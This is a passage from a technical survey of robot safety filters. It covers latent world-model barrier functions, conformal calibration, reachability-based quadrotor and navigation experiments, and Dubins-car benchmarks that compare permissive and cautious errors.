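All three repairs switch between two controllers. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, instead use the learned value function to make small corrections, as a barrier filter does. Their filter samples thousands of possible actions and keeps those that satisfy

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ c (Q(z, safest action) − ε),

where c is a constant between 0 and 1 and ε is a small allowance for learning errors. It then chooses the remaining action closest to the one proposed, or the safest action if none remains.

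An ordinary failure classifier makes this difficult. Its score jumps from high to low at the edge of the failure region and is nearly flat elsewhere. The value function inherits this shape, so many actions look equally safe until the last moment. The researchers prove that the steepest slope of V is at most

(steepest slope of ℓ) × max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL)},

where L limits how much one step can increase the distance between two states, and γL must be less than 1. A gentler classifier therefore guarantees a gentler value function. They train one by penalising slopes that differ from a chosen value along straight lines between safe and failed latent states. This requires no extra labels.

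Standard reinforcement learning also mostly samples the safety controller's own actions, but the filter has to evaluate the main controller's actions. Half of the training runs therefore use a task controller. Nakamura and colleagues say that safety cannot be formally guaranteed because the latent states, transitions and values are learned.

### Different states that look the same

Some errors would remain even if all this learning were perfect, because an encoder compresses its input and can give two different physical states the same latent state. A filter that sees only the latent state and the proposed action must make the same decision for both. If the action is safe in one state and leads to failure in the other, the filter is wrong about one of them.

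The camera may never have captured the missing information. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes an *estimation gap*, where the latent state leaves out something the robot needs to know now, such as the temperature of a pan seen only in an ordinary colour image. In a *prediction gap*, the robot can recognise a failure once it happens but not foresee it, as when it sees a spill but could not see beforehand that the bottle was full. In other cases, the information was in the image but the encoder discarded it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* points out that a second encoder can recover this discarded information, but not information the observations lack.

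Remembering earlier latent states helps only if they contain information about what the encoder discarded. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) presents a system where they contain none. In a simplified version, the state has two numbers, x and y, and the encoder keeps only x. The controller leaves x at zero, while y grows at a rate equal to its current value. The true safety margin is h = 1 − x − y.

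If y starts at zero, it stays there, and h is always 1. If y starts at 0.01, then h = 1 − 0.01eᵗ after t seconds, and the system fails after 4.6 seconds. The latent state is zero throughout both runs, and the latent model predicts it perfectly. UNISafe's disagreement, ACoFi's score and Cao and Bansal's prediction error are all computed from latent states and actions, so they would be the same in both runs. A *certificate* is a function that never exceeds the true margin. No function of the latent state can be a certificate here, because it would have to stay at one finite value while h falls without limit.

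The example depends on y being invisible, growing without limit and doing unlimited harm. If y affected how x moves, a program could estimate y from the history of x. If y shrank over time, or kept growing but could reduce h by only a limited amount, its effect would be bounded and the designer could allow for it with a fixed margin.

For systems with linear equations, Mootz and colleagues give a test that a designer can run before training a filter. It checks that the true margin does not depend on any pattern of motion that grows over time but does not show up in the encoder's output. Under some further conditions on how the system behaves, passing the test means that a suitable latent barrier function gives a finite guarantee about the real system, while failing it means that no continuous certificate exists. The test requires the real system's equations, which most users of world models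 lack.

### Two margins for a latent guarantee

When a latent guarantee is possible, it needs an allowance for errors in the latent model. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, define the model error η as the largest difference between how fast the encoded state really changes and how fast the latent model says it changes. Let φ(z) be a barrier function on latent states and L its steepest slope. The error can reduce the rate of change of φ by at most Lη, so

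dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lη.

The robot approaching a wall satisfied the same kind of inequality, and the same substitution shows that if φ starts at or above −Lη/α, it never falls below that value.

To extend this statement from latent states to the real system, Lutkus and colleagues accept a latent state as safe only if no unsafe physical state produces it. Every latent state with φ at or above −Lη/α must pass this check. The check also rejects safe physical states that the encoder cannot distinguish from unsafe ones. In the example with x and y, every latent state could come from an unsafe physical state, so none can be certified as safe.

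Mootz and colleagues add a second margin that measures this loss of information. For each latent state, they choose one physical state as a reference. The *fiber defect* D is the largest drop in the true margin h between a reference state and any other reachable state with the same latent state. If φ never exceeds h at the reference states, then

h ≥ −(Lη/α + D).

A perfect latent model removes only the first term. In one of their examples, the latent model is exact and the latent barrier function is 0.5, but a hidden quantity can lower the true margin to 0.1, so D is 0.4. If the hidden quantity decays more slowly, the true margin can fall below zero while the barrier function stays at 0.5. To guarantee that h is never negative, the designer has to raise the threshold on φ by both margins and check that the barrier condition still holds at the new threshold.

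They estimated both margins for 60 learned encoders that compressed the four-number state of a cart balancing a pole into two numbers. The cart had to stay on its track. Half of the encoders were also trained to make the cart's position easy to read from the latent state, which lowered the median estimate of D from 0.803 to 0.032. The estimated model error did not reflect this improvement and was slightly larger on average for these encoders.

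With α = 4, the estimated margins left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra goal. They left none for the 29 ordinary encoders whose controllers had kept the cart on the track in every test, so the theory could not certify those controllers. The calculation used samples of the true state, so it could be used to compare encoders but not to prove any of them safe.

### How many safe actions a filter must refuse

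A designer may have only recorded transitions, each labelled safe or unsafe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* shows how to use them to evaluate an encoder. Two recorded images almost never produce the same latent state, so the method groups similar latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the fraction of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

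If a filter makes one decision per cell and must refuse every recorded unsafe transition, it has to refuse every cell that contains one, including the safe transitions there. The overlap, which is the share of safe transitions in those cells, is therefore the smallest share the filter can refuse. It achieves this minimum by refusing only those cells. For example, if three cells contain 50, 30 and 20 safe transitions, and the last two also contain one unsafe transition each, the filter must refuse 50 of the 100 safe transitions to block the two unsafe ones.

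In a simulated maze, the overlap was 96 to 97% for a world model trained without safety labels. Adding the labels to its training reduced the overlap only to 94 to 96%. A separate encoder trained on the safety labels alone had an overlap of 44 to 46%.

These figures depend on cell size. With twice as many groups of latent states, the ordinary world model's overlap fell to 84–86%. A trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell, so the theorem sets no minimum for it. But no classifier that uses only the latent state and action can separate two physical states with exactly the same latent state.

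### What conformal calibration promises

AnySafe's calibration used pairs of matching images. A filter that scores the danger of each proposed action and refuses any that score at or above a threshold can instead be calibrated on unsafe actions left out of training. If a designer has 598 of these and wants the filter to accept at most 2% of new unsafe actions, they set the threshold at the 11th lowest score.

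The proof is by counting. If the new unsafe action comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking, assuming no ties. The filter accepts it only if it takes one of the lowest 11 places, so the probability of acceptance is 11/599, or about 1.8%. The proof requires *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the cases does not change their joint probability. Limiting the probability of acceptance to 2% requires at least 49 held-out unsafe actions, and limiting it to 0.1% requires at least 999.

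The bound holds for any encoder and any scoring method, though a poor one will usually refuse more safe actions. It is an average over all kinds of unsafe action. In the maze, the filter based on the ordinary world model accepted 1.8% of unsafe actions overall but 15.3% of those that were unsafe only because of a movable block, which its latent state did not show. Like the estimation-aware filter's guarantee, the bound applies to each case separately, not to a whole run. Refusing an action prevents failure only if the backup controller works.

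Using the filter can break the condition behind the proof. Suppose an engineer calibrates a filter on recordings of a driver who never brakes hard. Once the filter is on, it brakes fully near walls and takes the car into situations that the recordings do not contain. The threshold therefore does not account for errors in predicting hard braking. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this problem in their method, where the held-out runs may contain no recovery actions.

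A planner can break the condition too. The maze study calibrated its filters on random actions, and its bound does not yet cover actions proposed by a planner. A planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, so it may favour those whose dangers the world model fails to predict. Engineers could collect new calibration data with the planner and filter running, but the new threshold set from that data would again change the situations the robot gets into.

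## Flight and navigation experiments with imperfect equations or maps

Hand-written equations are easier to check than a learned world model because an engineer knows what each term describes and can often name the effects the equations leave out. Several groups have tested safety filters on robots with equations or maps they knew were incomplete.

### A vertical-flight model with a learned error

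Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, flew real quadrotors, small helicopters with four propellers. An on-board controller held each vehicle steady sideways, so the safety filter dealt only with vertical motion. The state is the altitude x and the vertical speed v, and the model is

dx/dt = v, dv/dt = ku − 9.8 + k₀ + d(x, v),

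where u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1. To find the constants k and k₀, the researchers put the vehicle on a scale and measured how much of its weight the propellers lifted at different commands. The failure region consists of altitudes below the floor at 0 m or above the ceiling at 2.8 m. The last term, d, stands for the effect of every vertical force that the rest of the equation omits.

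The program estimates d by subtracting the model's predicted acceleration from the measured acceleration, then fits a Gaussian process to these differences. This statistical method assumes that d is similar at similar states, and it gives a best estimate and a standard deviation for every state. The standard deviation is small near states the vehicle has visited and larger elsewhere. The disturbance bound at each state is the 95% interval, which covers values within 1.96 standard deviations of the estimate, and the reachability computation uses the worst error in that interval. The 95% applies to each state separately, so the chance that the bound holds at all states at once can be lower.

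Fisac and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds even if the bound is correct only along one contour of the value function V, meaning all the states where V equals some number between zero and its current value. The vehicle would have to cross this contour to reach the failure region, but on the contour the safety controller can always keep V from falling.

Checking whole contours during flight takes too much computation, so the experiments used a simpler test at the vehicle's current state. As new measurements arrive, the program recalculates the probability that d lies within the bound used to compute the safe set. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safety controller takes over, even if the vehicle is deep inside the computed safe set. For example, if new data shift the estimate of d by one standard deviation without changing the spread, the probability falls from 95% to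 about 83%, and a shift of two lowers it to about 48%. The test guarantees only that the safety controller will keep V from falling at that moment, with at least the calculated probability.

### Three flight experiments

In the first experiment, a reinforcement learning program had to learn to fly a path that alternated between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m. All its parameters started at zero, so it began by letting the quadrotor drop from mid-air. The safety controller, which used a fixed disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s², took over at the edge of the safe set, commanded full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. Control then passed back and forth between the two for a while. The interventions slowed the learning, because data recorded under the safety controller contain little information about the effects of the learner's own commands. The learner managed to climb after about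 40 seconds and roughly followed the path after 60 seconds, and the quadrotor never crashed.

In the second experiment, the safe set could change. The quadrotor started with the same ±1.5 m/s² bound, and after 10 seconds of flight the program estimated a new bound and recomputed the safe set, which took about two seconds. The new bound was based on too little data and was too narrow, which made the safe set too large. When the quadrotor measured disturbances close to the edge of the bound, the safety controller intervened several times and kept it away from the floor. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was between the first two in size, and low confidence triggered no further interventions. The quadrotor eventually flew outside its first, cautious safe set, but its whole path lay inside the final one.

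For the third experiment, the researchers used a lighter quadrotor that was more sensitive to wind and gave it a bound of ±2 m/s², which easily covered the model's error in still air. About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan on the floor. It pointed sideways and slightly upwards, so the airflow affected the quadrotor more at lower altitudes. The controllers that kept the quadrotor level and in place had to work harder, which produced a vertical force that the model did not include.

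Without the check on the model, the quadrotor hit the floor repeatedly, although its safety controller was designed for the worst disturbance within the bound. As on the icy road, the controller intervenes too late if the error exceeds the bound. Suppose full thrust slows a descent at 6 m/s² in still air and the bound is 2 m/s². The controller is then designed for a deceleration of 4 m/s², so if the quadrotor is descending at 2 m/s, the controller applies full thrust at a height of 0.5 m. If the airflow reduces the deceleration by 3 m/s² instead, the quadrotor hits the floor at 1 m/s.

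With the check on, the program detected the mismatch as the quadrotor approached the floor. The safety controller took over early and kept the quadrotor out of the affected region for the rest of the flight, even when the planned path led back into it.

The quadrotor could retreat because the airflow weakened with height. It could detect a mild disturbance before it reached a dangerous one, and climbing took it out of the airflow. The car on the slippery road gets no such warning before it brakes, and a quadrotor that suddenly lost thrust at every altitude could not escape by climbing.

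These experiments used physical hardware, but only two quadrotors moving up and down in a room where a motion-capture system measured their state. The results describe individual flights and do not give a failure rate. Fisac and colleagues note that both the Gaussian process and the reachability computation scale poorly to models with more variables.

### Learning under a barrier certificate

Barrier functions can use the same kind of learned error. Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, simulated a quadrotor that weighed 1.4 times as much as its model assumed and flew in a constant wind that the model left out. The wind added an acceleration of 0.1 g.

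The filter adds the Gaussian process's estimate of the missing force to the model and tightens the barrier condition in proportion to the standard deviation. Two standard deviations give 95.5% confidence at each state, and three give 99.7%. The quadrotor starts with a small safe set and repeatedly flies to the state inside it where the estimate is least certain, while the filter corrects its commands. Each measurement reduces the uncertainty, so the program can enlarge the safe set.

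Before enlarging the set, the program has to confirm that the barrier condition holds throughout the new one. The new set contains infinitely many states, so the program checks a finite number and uses limits on how quickly h and its rate of change can vary between neighbouring states. If the condition holds by a wide margin at one state, it must also hold for some distance around that state. The program therefore needs few checks near the centre of the set and many near the edge.

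In the simulation, the quadrotor had to stay within an ellipsoid 1.2 m high and 0.8 m wide while flying up and down. The barrier function included the term −μv², where v is the vertical speed, so a smaller μ allowed faster flight. Learning reduced μ from 6.3 to 0.6, which raised the permitted speed at the centre from about 0.40 to 1.29 m/s. The quadrotor never left its certified safe set.

The simulated errors did not change during the flight, so this result does not show how the method would respond to a sudden disturbance such as the fan. In a separate path-tracking simulation, Wang and colleagues found that the learned model worked better in unexplored places when it ignored the quadrotor's position. They suggest that position mattered little in their set-up, although it would have mattered a great deal near the fan.

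### Estimating an unknown mass during operation

Both quadrotor studies treat the missing force as a function of the state alone. Shih, Meier and Rai argue in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* that real robots easily violate this assumption. If a vehicle is heavier than modeled, like the one Wang and colleagues simulated, the size of the error also depends on the thrust command. Fisac and colleagues say their theory can be adapted to such cases.

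Shih and colleagues instead estimate the unknown quantity, such as the mass at the end of a robot arm. Before deployment, they use reinforcement learning to train a safety controller that takes both the state and the mass as inputs. During operation, the program keeps a range of plausible masses, simulates the safety controller from the current state with many of these masses, and records the smallest margin. If that margin is too small, the safety controller takes over. Data from each movement then narrow the range. The method is fast because it evaluates only the current state instead of recomputing the whole safe set. Each evaluation took 0.10 to 0.25 seconds for their arms and quadrotor.

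They prove that this never overestimates safety over the simulated period if the true mass is one of a finite list of candidates. When the mass can take any value in a range, the program tests only a sample of values, so the guarantee no longer holds.

All their experiments were simulated. In one, a car moved at 2.0 m/s although its model assumed 1.8 m/s. The car hit an obstacle when its safe set was based on the wrong speed, but avoided the obstacle and reached its goal when the safe set used the updated estimate. When the program kept its initial speed range of 1.2 to 2.4 m/s, the car was safe but turned away so early that it missed the goal.

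The table gives the percentage of trials without a collision when the robots started in difficult positions and their true mass was up to 30% lower than the model assumed. Each percentage comes from 200 trials.

| Robot | State variables | Safe set from the assumed mass | Updated safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm | 4 | 85 | 99.5 |
| Three-link arm | 6 | 27.5 | 39.5 |
| Three-link arm with damping | 6 | 64.5 | 87 |
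| Quadrotor | 8 | 85 | 95 |

From random starting positions, the two methods performed about equally well because the robots rarely came near the obstacle. In the difficult positions, updating helped every robot, but the three-link arm still collided in about 60% of trials. Damping made the same arm much safer because, as Shih and colleagues explain, it makes a good safety controller easier to learn. A better mass estimate therefore cannot make up for a poor safety controller. They add that real arms have errors their method does not cover, such as friction that changes with the arm's position.

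### Treating unseen space as an obstacle

A robot entering an unfamiliar building may have accurate equations of motion but no map. Its failure region is then incomplete because the obstacles' locations are unknown. The robot can still track which places its sensors have not yet covered and treat them all as obstacles.

Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, built a reachability filter on this rule. The robot starts in a small area known to be free. The filter treats everything outside this area as an obstacle when it computes the safe set, and recomputes the set as the sensors reveal more free space. In the braking car example, the edge of the sensed area replaces the wall. At 20 m/s, the filter brakes when less than 25 m of road ahead is known to be clear, even if there is no obstacle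 beyond it.

If obstacles do not move, new observations can only enlarge the known free space. An old safe set therefore remains valid while the computer calculates the next one, though it may restrict the robot more than necessary.

A full recomputation for a simulated car with three state variables took between 21 and 52 seconds on average, depending on the sensor and the planner. The researchers shortened it by starting from the previous value function and resetting only the newly revealed states to their margin ℓ. The previous values never exceed the new margins, because the free space has only grown. The result therefore never exceeds the exact value function, so an error can exclude safe states but cannot include unsafe ones. They then updated only the revealed states and their neighbours, spreading outwards until the values stopped changing. This cut the average time to between 0.6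 and 1.2 seconds, and the result wrongly excluded about 0.2 to 0.5% of states.

The simulated car reached its goal without colliding, whichever of the two planners and two sensors it used, despite a disturbance of up to 0.1 m/s in each direction. The filter intervened more often with a camera than with a laser scanner that covered all directions, because the camera's narrow view left more space unseen. In a simulation based on scans of a real building, a neural-network planner drove the robot into a door when it ran without the filter. With the filter, the robot turned on the spot near the doorway to see more and then passed through.

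Bajcsy and colleagues also tested the filter on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in a single set-up in a cluttered room. The robot hit a chair while turning a corner when it used the planner alone, but it avoided the chair and reached its goal when the filter was added. Building the map on the move caused delays and errors, so the researchers mapped the room in advance and gave the filter only the parts of this map within the camera's view. The test therefore does not show whether the filter can cope with those errors. The filter's guarantee also assumes perfect sensing. The filter treats unseen space as solid, but this does not protect the robot from a glass door that the sensor reports as free space.

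A neural network can make the updates faster still. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025), in *ORN-CBF*, train one on reachability solutions for many surroundings, so that it produces a barrier function directly from what the robot currently observes. The network learns only the difference between the margin and the value function:

h(s) = ℓ(s) − r(s), with r(s) ≥ 0.

Because r is never negative, training errors cannot place an observed obstacle inside the safe set, but they can still misplace the point past which a collision is unavoidable. For the braking car, r should be v²/16, and a network that always outputs zero would classify the car as safe until it touched the wall. In simulations and physical tests with a ground robot and a quadrotor, the method succeeded more often than the alternatives, including in surroundings unlike its training data.

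### Moving obstacles

When obstacles move, space that was free a moment ago may no longer be free. Derajić and colleagues address this in *CN-CBF* by describing each pedestrian's position and motion relative to the robot. A collision then corresponds to the same region of relative states wherever the two are, and the pedestrian takes the part of the opponent in the reachability game. The filter combines the barrier values h₁, …, h_M for M pedestrians into

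h = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_M)),

where β is a positive constant. The result is never higher than the smallest of the individual values. With β = 10, one pedestrian with a value of 0.5 gives h = 0.5, two such pedestrians give 0.43, and four give 0.36.

Training on one pedestrian at a time takes minutes, compared with dozens of hours for a method that treats several together. But separate calculations cannot detect when a robot between two pedestrians can avoid either one but not both. A pedestrian who suddenly comes into view can also make the robot's current state unsafe. The researchers note that a sensor with a wide enough view reduces this risk.

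They tested the filter in simulated crowds whose pedestrians did not try to avoid the robot. It raised the success rate by up to 18% over the strongest alternative, with similar or shorter paths and travel times. They also demonstrated it on a real ground robot and quadrotor.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation in Unknown and Dynamic Environments* (Derajić, 2026) extends this work to systems with up to 13 state variables, too many for a grid. For many machines, the rate at which the value function changes is linear in the action, so the best action is always an extreme one, such as full braking or full steering to one side. A program can therefore search sequences of extreme actions for the safest outcome and use the results to train a network. The method produces only candidate barrier functions, and tests on 15 systems cannot prove that the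 barrier condition holds at every state. Derajić also notes that a robot that plans for the worst that pedestrians might do may find no permitted way forward in a dense crowd and stop, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*.

A filter can avoid some of this caution by predicting how an obstacle will move. *Geometry-Evolving Barrier Functions for Safety Evaluation in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Belardinelli and Abate, 2026) assumes that a known equation gives the obstacle's motion exactly. Its method computes the value function and its local shape only along one expected path of the robot and the obstacle, which takes far less computation than computing them on a grid. In collision-avoidance benchmarks, it closely matched the reachability solution near that path. The calculation includes no disturbance, so its result can be wrong if a pedestrian stops or turns unexpectedly.

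## Simulations in which the true safe set is known

The experiments with the fan and the cluttered room showed whether a filter prevented crashes, but not whether its safe set was correct, because the true set was unknown. In a small simulation, researchers write the equations themselves, so they can solve the reachability problem on a grid and compare a learned filter with the solution at each state.

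This comparison separates permissive errors, where the filter labels an unsafe state safe and may let the system fail, from cautious errors, where it labels a safe state unsafe and restricts the system for no benefit. Counting crashes reveals only permissive errors, and only in states that the system reaches.

### The Dubins car

Most of these tests use the *Dubins car*, a standard simplified vehicle that drives forwards at a constant speed while the controller sets how fast it turns. Its state consists of two position coordinates, x and y, and a heading θ. After a time step Δt, the new state is

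(x + vΔt cos θ, y + vΔt sin θ, θ + aΔt),

where v is the speed and a is the turning rate. In the tests by Nakamura and colleagues and by Seo and colleagues, the car moves at 1 m/s, a step lasts 0.05 seconds, and the controller can go straight or turn either way at 1.25 radians per second. The car cannot stop, and its tightest turn follows a circle with a radius of 0.8 m.

Suppose a car with a turning radius of 0.8 m is heading for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The turning circle misses the obstacle only if the centres of the two circles are at least 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 m apart. By Pythagoras, the car must begin to turn at least √(1.3² − 0.8²) = 1.02 m from the obstacle's centre. The unsafe set therefore extends about half a metre in front of the obstacle.

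The simulated system has only three state variables, so a grid can represent the true safe set accurately. The latent safety filters in these tests have to learn that set from images.

### Images compared with the true state

Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on 2,000 runs with random steering. Each observation was an image and the car's heading. They trained one safety filter using this world model and, for comparison, another using the true state, the exact equations and the exact obstacle. They used the same reinforcement learning software to learn both filters' value functions, so they attribute any loss of accuracy in the image-based filter to its world model.

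The image-based filter had an F1 score of 0.984, compared with 0.987 for the filter given the true state. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect filter, combines the share of states labelled safe that are safe with the share of safe states that are labelled safe. Because it gives both kinds of error the same weight, it doesn't show that the image-based filter missed fewer unsafe states but rejected more safe ones.

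The researchers also started the car in 250 states from which an exact controller would avoid the obstacle. The image-based filter's controller avoided it from 240 of them, and the other filter's controller from 246. The car crashed more often with the image-based filter, even though that filter missed fewer unsafe states. Recognising a dangerous state does not guarantee that the controller will choose the right turn.

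Timing can cause many more crashes than these learning errors. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes a simulated Dubins car among four round obstacles, with exact dynamics, perfect knowledge of the state and a deliberately unsafe main controller. An ordinary reachability filter took over too late and kept the car safe in only 5 to 11 of 100 runs, depending on the time step. Expanding the unsafe set by one time step raised this to between 67 and 89 runs.

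Nakamura and colleagues then removed every right turn from the training data. The new filter labelled states unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. Suppose the obstacle's centre is 0.3 m to the left of the car's path. A right turn avoids the obstacle if it starts at least 0.69 m before the car draws level with the centre, while a left turn has to start at least 1.20 m before. Between those two points the car is safe, but a filter trained without right turns would override its driver.

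### A failure region missing from the data

That filter was too cautious because its data didn't include a way to escape, but missing data about a danger can make a filter too permissive. Seo and colleagues counted every position more than 0.6 m above or below the middle of the map as a failure, and trained a world model on 1,000 runs that never entered those areas. A similar gap had earlier caused a world model to predict that their car would jump to safety.

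UNISafe treats strong disagreement among its ten networks as a failure. With its calibrated threshold, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94, which is the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that it labelled correctly. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 reduced the accuracy to 0.90, and raising it by 0.3 reduced it to 0.71, because the filter then accepted more than half of the unsafe states.

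The conformal calibration on 500 held-out runs could not have revealed this, because it limits only false alarms in familiar places. Raising the threshold makes those false alarms even rarer.

An alternative filter checked whether the predicted latent state itself looked familiar. It labelled 44% of the unsafe states safe, as one would expect if imagined cars jump to familiar places. Its controller kept the car safe in 64% of runs, compared with 97% for UNISafe.

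Seo and colleagues also tested the filters on a known obstacle when the recordings contained few failures. They combined 1,000 careful runs, which never entered the unsafe set, with a varying number of random ones. With 50 random runs, only about 1% of recorded states were failures, and balanced accuracy was 0.84 for an ordinary latent filter and 0.94 for UNISafe. With 500 random runs, both reached 0.97, so the disagreement signal no longer improved accuracy.

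The measured improvement depended on the choice of starting states. Across about 10,000 safe starts, the ordinary filter's controller avoided the obstacle in 98% of runs and UNISafe's in 97%. In 181 harder starts, with the car pointing towards the obstacle, the figures were 63% and 82%.

### A change in the dynamics after training

Networks can also all make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 normal runs and then added a slippery patch that made the car 1.5 times faster. For the car in the earlier calculation, this would increase the minimum turning radius from 0.8 to 1.2 m, so the car would have to start turning 1.20 m from the obstacle's centre instead of 1.02 m. A filter that uses the old speed would start the turn too late.

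In the example, UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car hit the obstacle. A map of the disagreement at different positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the patch and the normal road. The value-consistency score used by ACoFi stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch, and that car also crashed.

The distance between the predicted and observed latent states rose sharply when the car entered the patch. Cao and Bansal's filter, which uses this prediction error, intervened while there was still room to turn and steered the car away. Cao and Bansal illustrate the Dubins-car result with individual runs and give no failure rates, so the example shows that the other two signals can miss a change in dynamics, but not how often they do.

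Disagreement can also fall while prediction errors grow. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of world model used in these car tests on four other simulated tasks, including running, hopping and swinging up a pole. They started the model in unfamiliar states and had it predict 50 steps without new observations. Disagreement among five networks was high at first but soon fell to the level seen in familiar states, while the predicted body positions moved further from the simulator's.

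Berger and colleagues suggest that the predictions are drawn towards parts of the latent space where training data are plentiful. They describe their visual evidence as observations, not definitive findings. If they are right, a filter that checks disagreement at every predicted step can still learn from a false escape, because most steps after the first error resemble the training data.

### Disturbances that the model has seen

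Some uncertainty remains even when the recordings include its source. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) trained a world model on 4,000 runs with random pushes of up to 0.3 m/s along each axis, which the filter could not observe. They computed the true unsafe set for the worst possible pushes and compared several latent filters with it.

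The ordinary filter used the average value over the model's predictions, and another used the worst of ten sampled predictions. Four risk-sensitive filters gave extra weight to bad outcomes. The proposed method let an opponent choose the worst prediction from a set limited by conformal calibration. The set also excluded latent states unlike the training data, because otherwise the opponent could choose states that represent impossible failures.

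They then tested the filters on 1,000 sequences of commands, half of which would cause a failure under the worst pushes. The car failed in 21.8% of runs with the ordinary filter, 8.4 to 19.7% with the risk-sensitive filters, 3.4% with the worst-of-ten filter and 2.1% with the calibrated filter.

### Permissive and cautious errors

The table gives two error rates for the Dubins-car tests that measured them. The first column of figures is the percentage of truly unsafe states that the filter labelled safe, and the second is the percentage of truly safe states that it labelled unsafe.

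| Test | Filter | Too permissive | Too cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied training data (Nakamura and colleagues) | True state | 5 | 1 |
| | Images | 1 | 3 |
| Failure region never seen (Seo and colleagues) | UNISafe, calibrated threshold | 5 | 7 |
| | Threshold 0.3 higher | 56 | 1 |
| | Threshold 0.3 lower | 3 | 15 |
| Few recorded failures (Seo and colleagues) | Ordinary latent filter | 30 | about 2 |
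| | UNISafe | 5 | about 7 |
| Hidden pushes (Seo and Bajcsy) | Average prediction | 34 | 0 |
| | Worst of ten samples | 2 | 16 |
| | Worst calibrated prediction | 7 | 2 |

When the recordings lacked failures or the filter averaged over disturbances, the ordinary filters mostly erred by accepting unsafe states. Users might not notice these errors, because a permissive filter rarely interferes. The repairs made the filters more cautious, but to different degrees. With hidden pushes, the worst-of-ten filter rejected 16% of the safe states, while the calibrated filter rejected 2% and still caught most of the unsafe states.

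The slippery patch is missing from the table because Cao and Bansal did not measure these percentages. The patch made the filter too permissive, since the car needed more room than the model predicted. A patch that slowed the car would make the same filter too cautious.

### An encoder that drops the obstacle

If the latent state lacks the information needed to tell safe states from unsafe ones, changing the threshold can only trade one kind of error for the other. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* tests this with a ball that a planner pushes through a U-shaped maze. A block stands in a different place in each episode. The camera images show the block, but the ball's measured position and speed do not reveal it.

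The simulator determines the correct labels by carrying out each action, applying the brakes and recording any contact with a wall or the block. An action is therefore "safe" only if braking afterwards avoids contact, which is a stricter condition than membership in the largest safe set.

The study compares an ordinary world model, the same model with safety labels added to its training, and a separate encoder trained only on those labels. The same small classifier scores actions on each latent state, and conformal calibration sets each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. The overlap is again the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe transition.

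The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes to test whether an encoder keeps information about the block. The scenes in each pair differ only in the block's position, and the proposed action is safe in one and unsafe in the other. The table gives all results in per cent and includes, for reference, a filter that receives the full state from the simulator.

| Result | No filter | Full state | Ordinary world model | World model with labels | Separate encoder |
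|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | – | – | 96–97 | 94–96 | 44–46 |
| Safe actions refused | – | 26 | 30 | 32 | 16 |
| Unsafe actions accepted when the block is the cause | – | – | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | – | – | 0 | 10 | 86 |
| Goals reached | 72 | 74 | 39 | 32 | 72 |
| Episodes ending in contact with a wall | 37 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Episodes ending in contact with the block | 11 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

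The ordinary world model gave the two scenes of each pair almost identical latent states. Its filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The near-identical states made the filter too cautious in some scenes and too permissive in others, and no threshold could have corrected both errors.

The separate encoder reduced both. With its filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and far fewer episodes ended in contact. The ball still hit walls more often than with the other two latent filters, which often stopped it before it reached a wall or a goal.

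The advantage depended on how strict the calibration was. When the filters could accept 20% of unsafe actions, all three refused about 4% of the safe ones. The figures also depend on the classifier. At the 2% level, the same classifier refused more safe actions when given the full state than when given the separate encoder's latent state, even though the full state contains everything relevant. The latent state already held the information in a form the classifier could use more easily. The study covers one maze and one world model. Its planner runs also used a different classifier for the separate encoder.

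No warning signal in these tests would have caught every fault. Disagreement revealed the unseen failure region but not the slippery patch. Prediction error revealed the patch, but in the unseen region the error might become large only after the car had entered and failed. Neither signal is likely to reveal the missing block before the ball hits it, because the ordinary latent state hardly changes when the block moves. The separate encoder solved that problem only because its training labels included collisions with the block.

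### From a small map to the open world

These tasks are small enough for the recordings to cover them thoroughly. Nakamura and colleagues' 2,000 runs contained up to 200,000 steps, all inside a square 2 m wide, with three possible actions at each step. A household robot has many more joints and possible actions and encounters many more objects, so no comparable set of recordings could cover them. The true safe set could not be computed either, since no grid could cover so many variables.

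The images also show almost everything that matters. Apart from the hidden pushes and the change in speed, a Dubins car's danger depends on where it is, where it is heading and where the obstacles are. A high score on the car task says little about hazards that an image may not reveal, such as the hot pan and the full bottle in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*

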